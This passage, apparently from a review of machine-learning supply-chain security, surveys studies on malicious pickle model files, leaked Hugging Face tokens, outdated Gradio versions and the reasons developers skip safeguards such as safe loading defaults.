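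Nguyen and colleagues call the model's pickle file confirmed malicious but do not describe anything harmful it does. By December 2024 the repository also had safetensors weights, which recent versions of the `transformers` library load instead of the pickle file when both are available. Many of the 449 projects may therefore never have opened the pickle file. One of them, the automation tool Activepieces, refers to the model in a plug-in that connects to Hugging Face. The plug-in may send text to Hugging Face's servers without downloading the model.

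Publishers had made 24 other models from this one, and only four of those had moved to safetensors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the danger may have spread to the other 20, but the library normally writes a new file when someone saves a fine-tuned model, so a new pickle file need not contain any harmful instructions from the old one. The people most at risk were those who opened the original pickle file to fine-tune the model.

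### Secrets left in public

Even a careful user depends on the publisher to keep its access tokens secret. In late 2023 the security company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code, some of which would have let someone change the models of major developers.

Developers still publish secrets of all kinds. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. GitGuardian detected about 23.8 million secrets in changes that developers made to public GitHub projects during 2024, 25% more than the year before. Of the 69.6 million projects it scanned, 4.6% contained at least one. These figures depend on what the company's software recognises as a secret, and many may no longer have worked.

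*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined about 970,000 AI applications on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate. About 0.5% of them contained secrets in their code or other files. These included 3,418 different secrets, 125 of them Hugging Face keys. Most of the exposed secrets were on Hugging Face, even though the site scans for them.

Some applications also print secrets in logs that anyone can read. The researchers' software flagged 936 applications on Hugging Face for this. They checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed the problem in 94 (19%), while the rest were false alarms.

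A low percentage is not very reassuring, because one working token may let someone change a popular model. The 14 tokens that an OpenAI model found in July 2026 were all in one public dataset.

### Old versions of software

Many of the same applications ran on outdated software. *Your Space is My Zone* found that 139,475 applications, 14% of those in the study, used a version of Gradio with at least one known flaw that can let an attacker run code. Gradio is a toolkit for building an application's web page. It and another toolkit, Streamlit, together accounted for about half of the applications on Hugging Face, so at least 30% or so of those built with Gradio had a vulnerable version.

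The researchers identified these applications by version number and did not try to attack them. A flaw may do no harm in an application that doesn't use the affected feature. Many are probably old demonstrations that nobody maintains, but visitors can still use them, and they may still contain their owners' secrets.

The evidence on Keras is weaker. Digregorio and colleagues present the many downloads of 2023 versions only as a hint of slow adoption. Automated systems may install the same old version many times a day, and some projects keep an old version on purpose so that their earlier results remain reproducible.

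*LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends pinning models for a similar reason. But developers still need to update the library that loads the model, because if they pin that too and never return to it, known security flaws will remain.

### Ignorance, convenience or defaults

People might neglect these precautions because they don't understand the danger, find the precautions inconvenient, or accept their software's defaults.

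In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 83% of participants worried that loading a model could run code when `safe_mode` was off, so most knew about the risk. They seem to have known less about the limits of the protection. Siddiq and colleagues also found misunderstandings about how a particular setting works. The survey's participants rated their own expertise at 3.5 out of 5 on average, so people with less experience may be less aware that loading a model can run code.

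Convenience also appears to matter. Many of the developers' complaints were about getting a model to work, and some developers removed a safeguard to do so. *SafePickle* (2026) argues that people keep choosing pickle because it is convenient and flexible, and that PyTorch's restricted loader disrupts legitimate work by rejecting 15% of the files on Hugging Face. That figure resembles the one from Kellas and colleagues, which covered only popular repositories that offered nothing but pickle files, so the share across the whole site is probably lower. People might also keep using pickle because they have old files or have never heard of the alternatives.

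Defaults probably explain much of the unsafe loading that Nguyen and colleagues found. In about half of the unsafe loading paths, the developer had called a common function that the researchers believe offers no protection. Sample code encourages the same habit. Siddiq and colleagues note that the code samples on Hugging Face's model cards have no warning beside `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets also skips checksums unless the user asks for them.

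None of these studies compared a developer's answers with the same developer's code, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may care more about performance and ease of use or may not know the risks, but leave the question to future surveys.

Better defaults could help, whichever cause matters most. When PyTorch made `weights_only=True` the default, it protected users who updated, even if they had never heard of the setting. But people will keep a strict default only if it rejects few harmless models, because each rejection gives someone a reason to disable it, as Flair's developers did.
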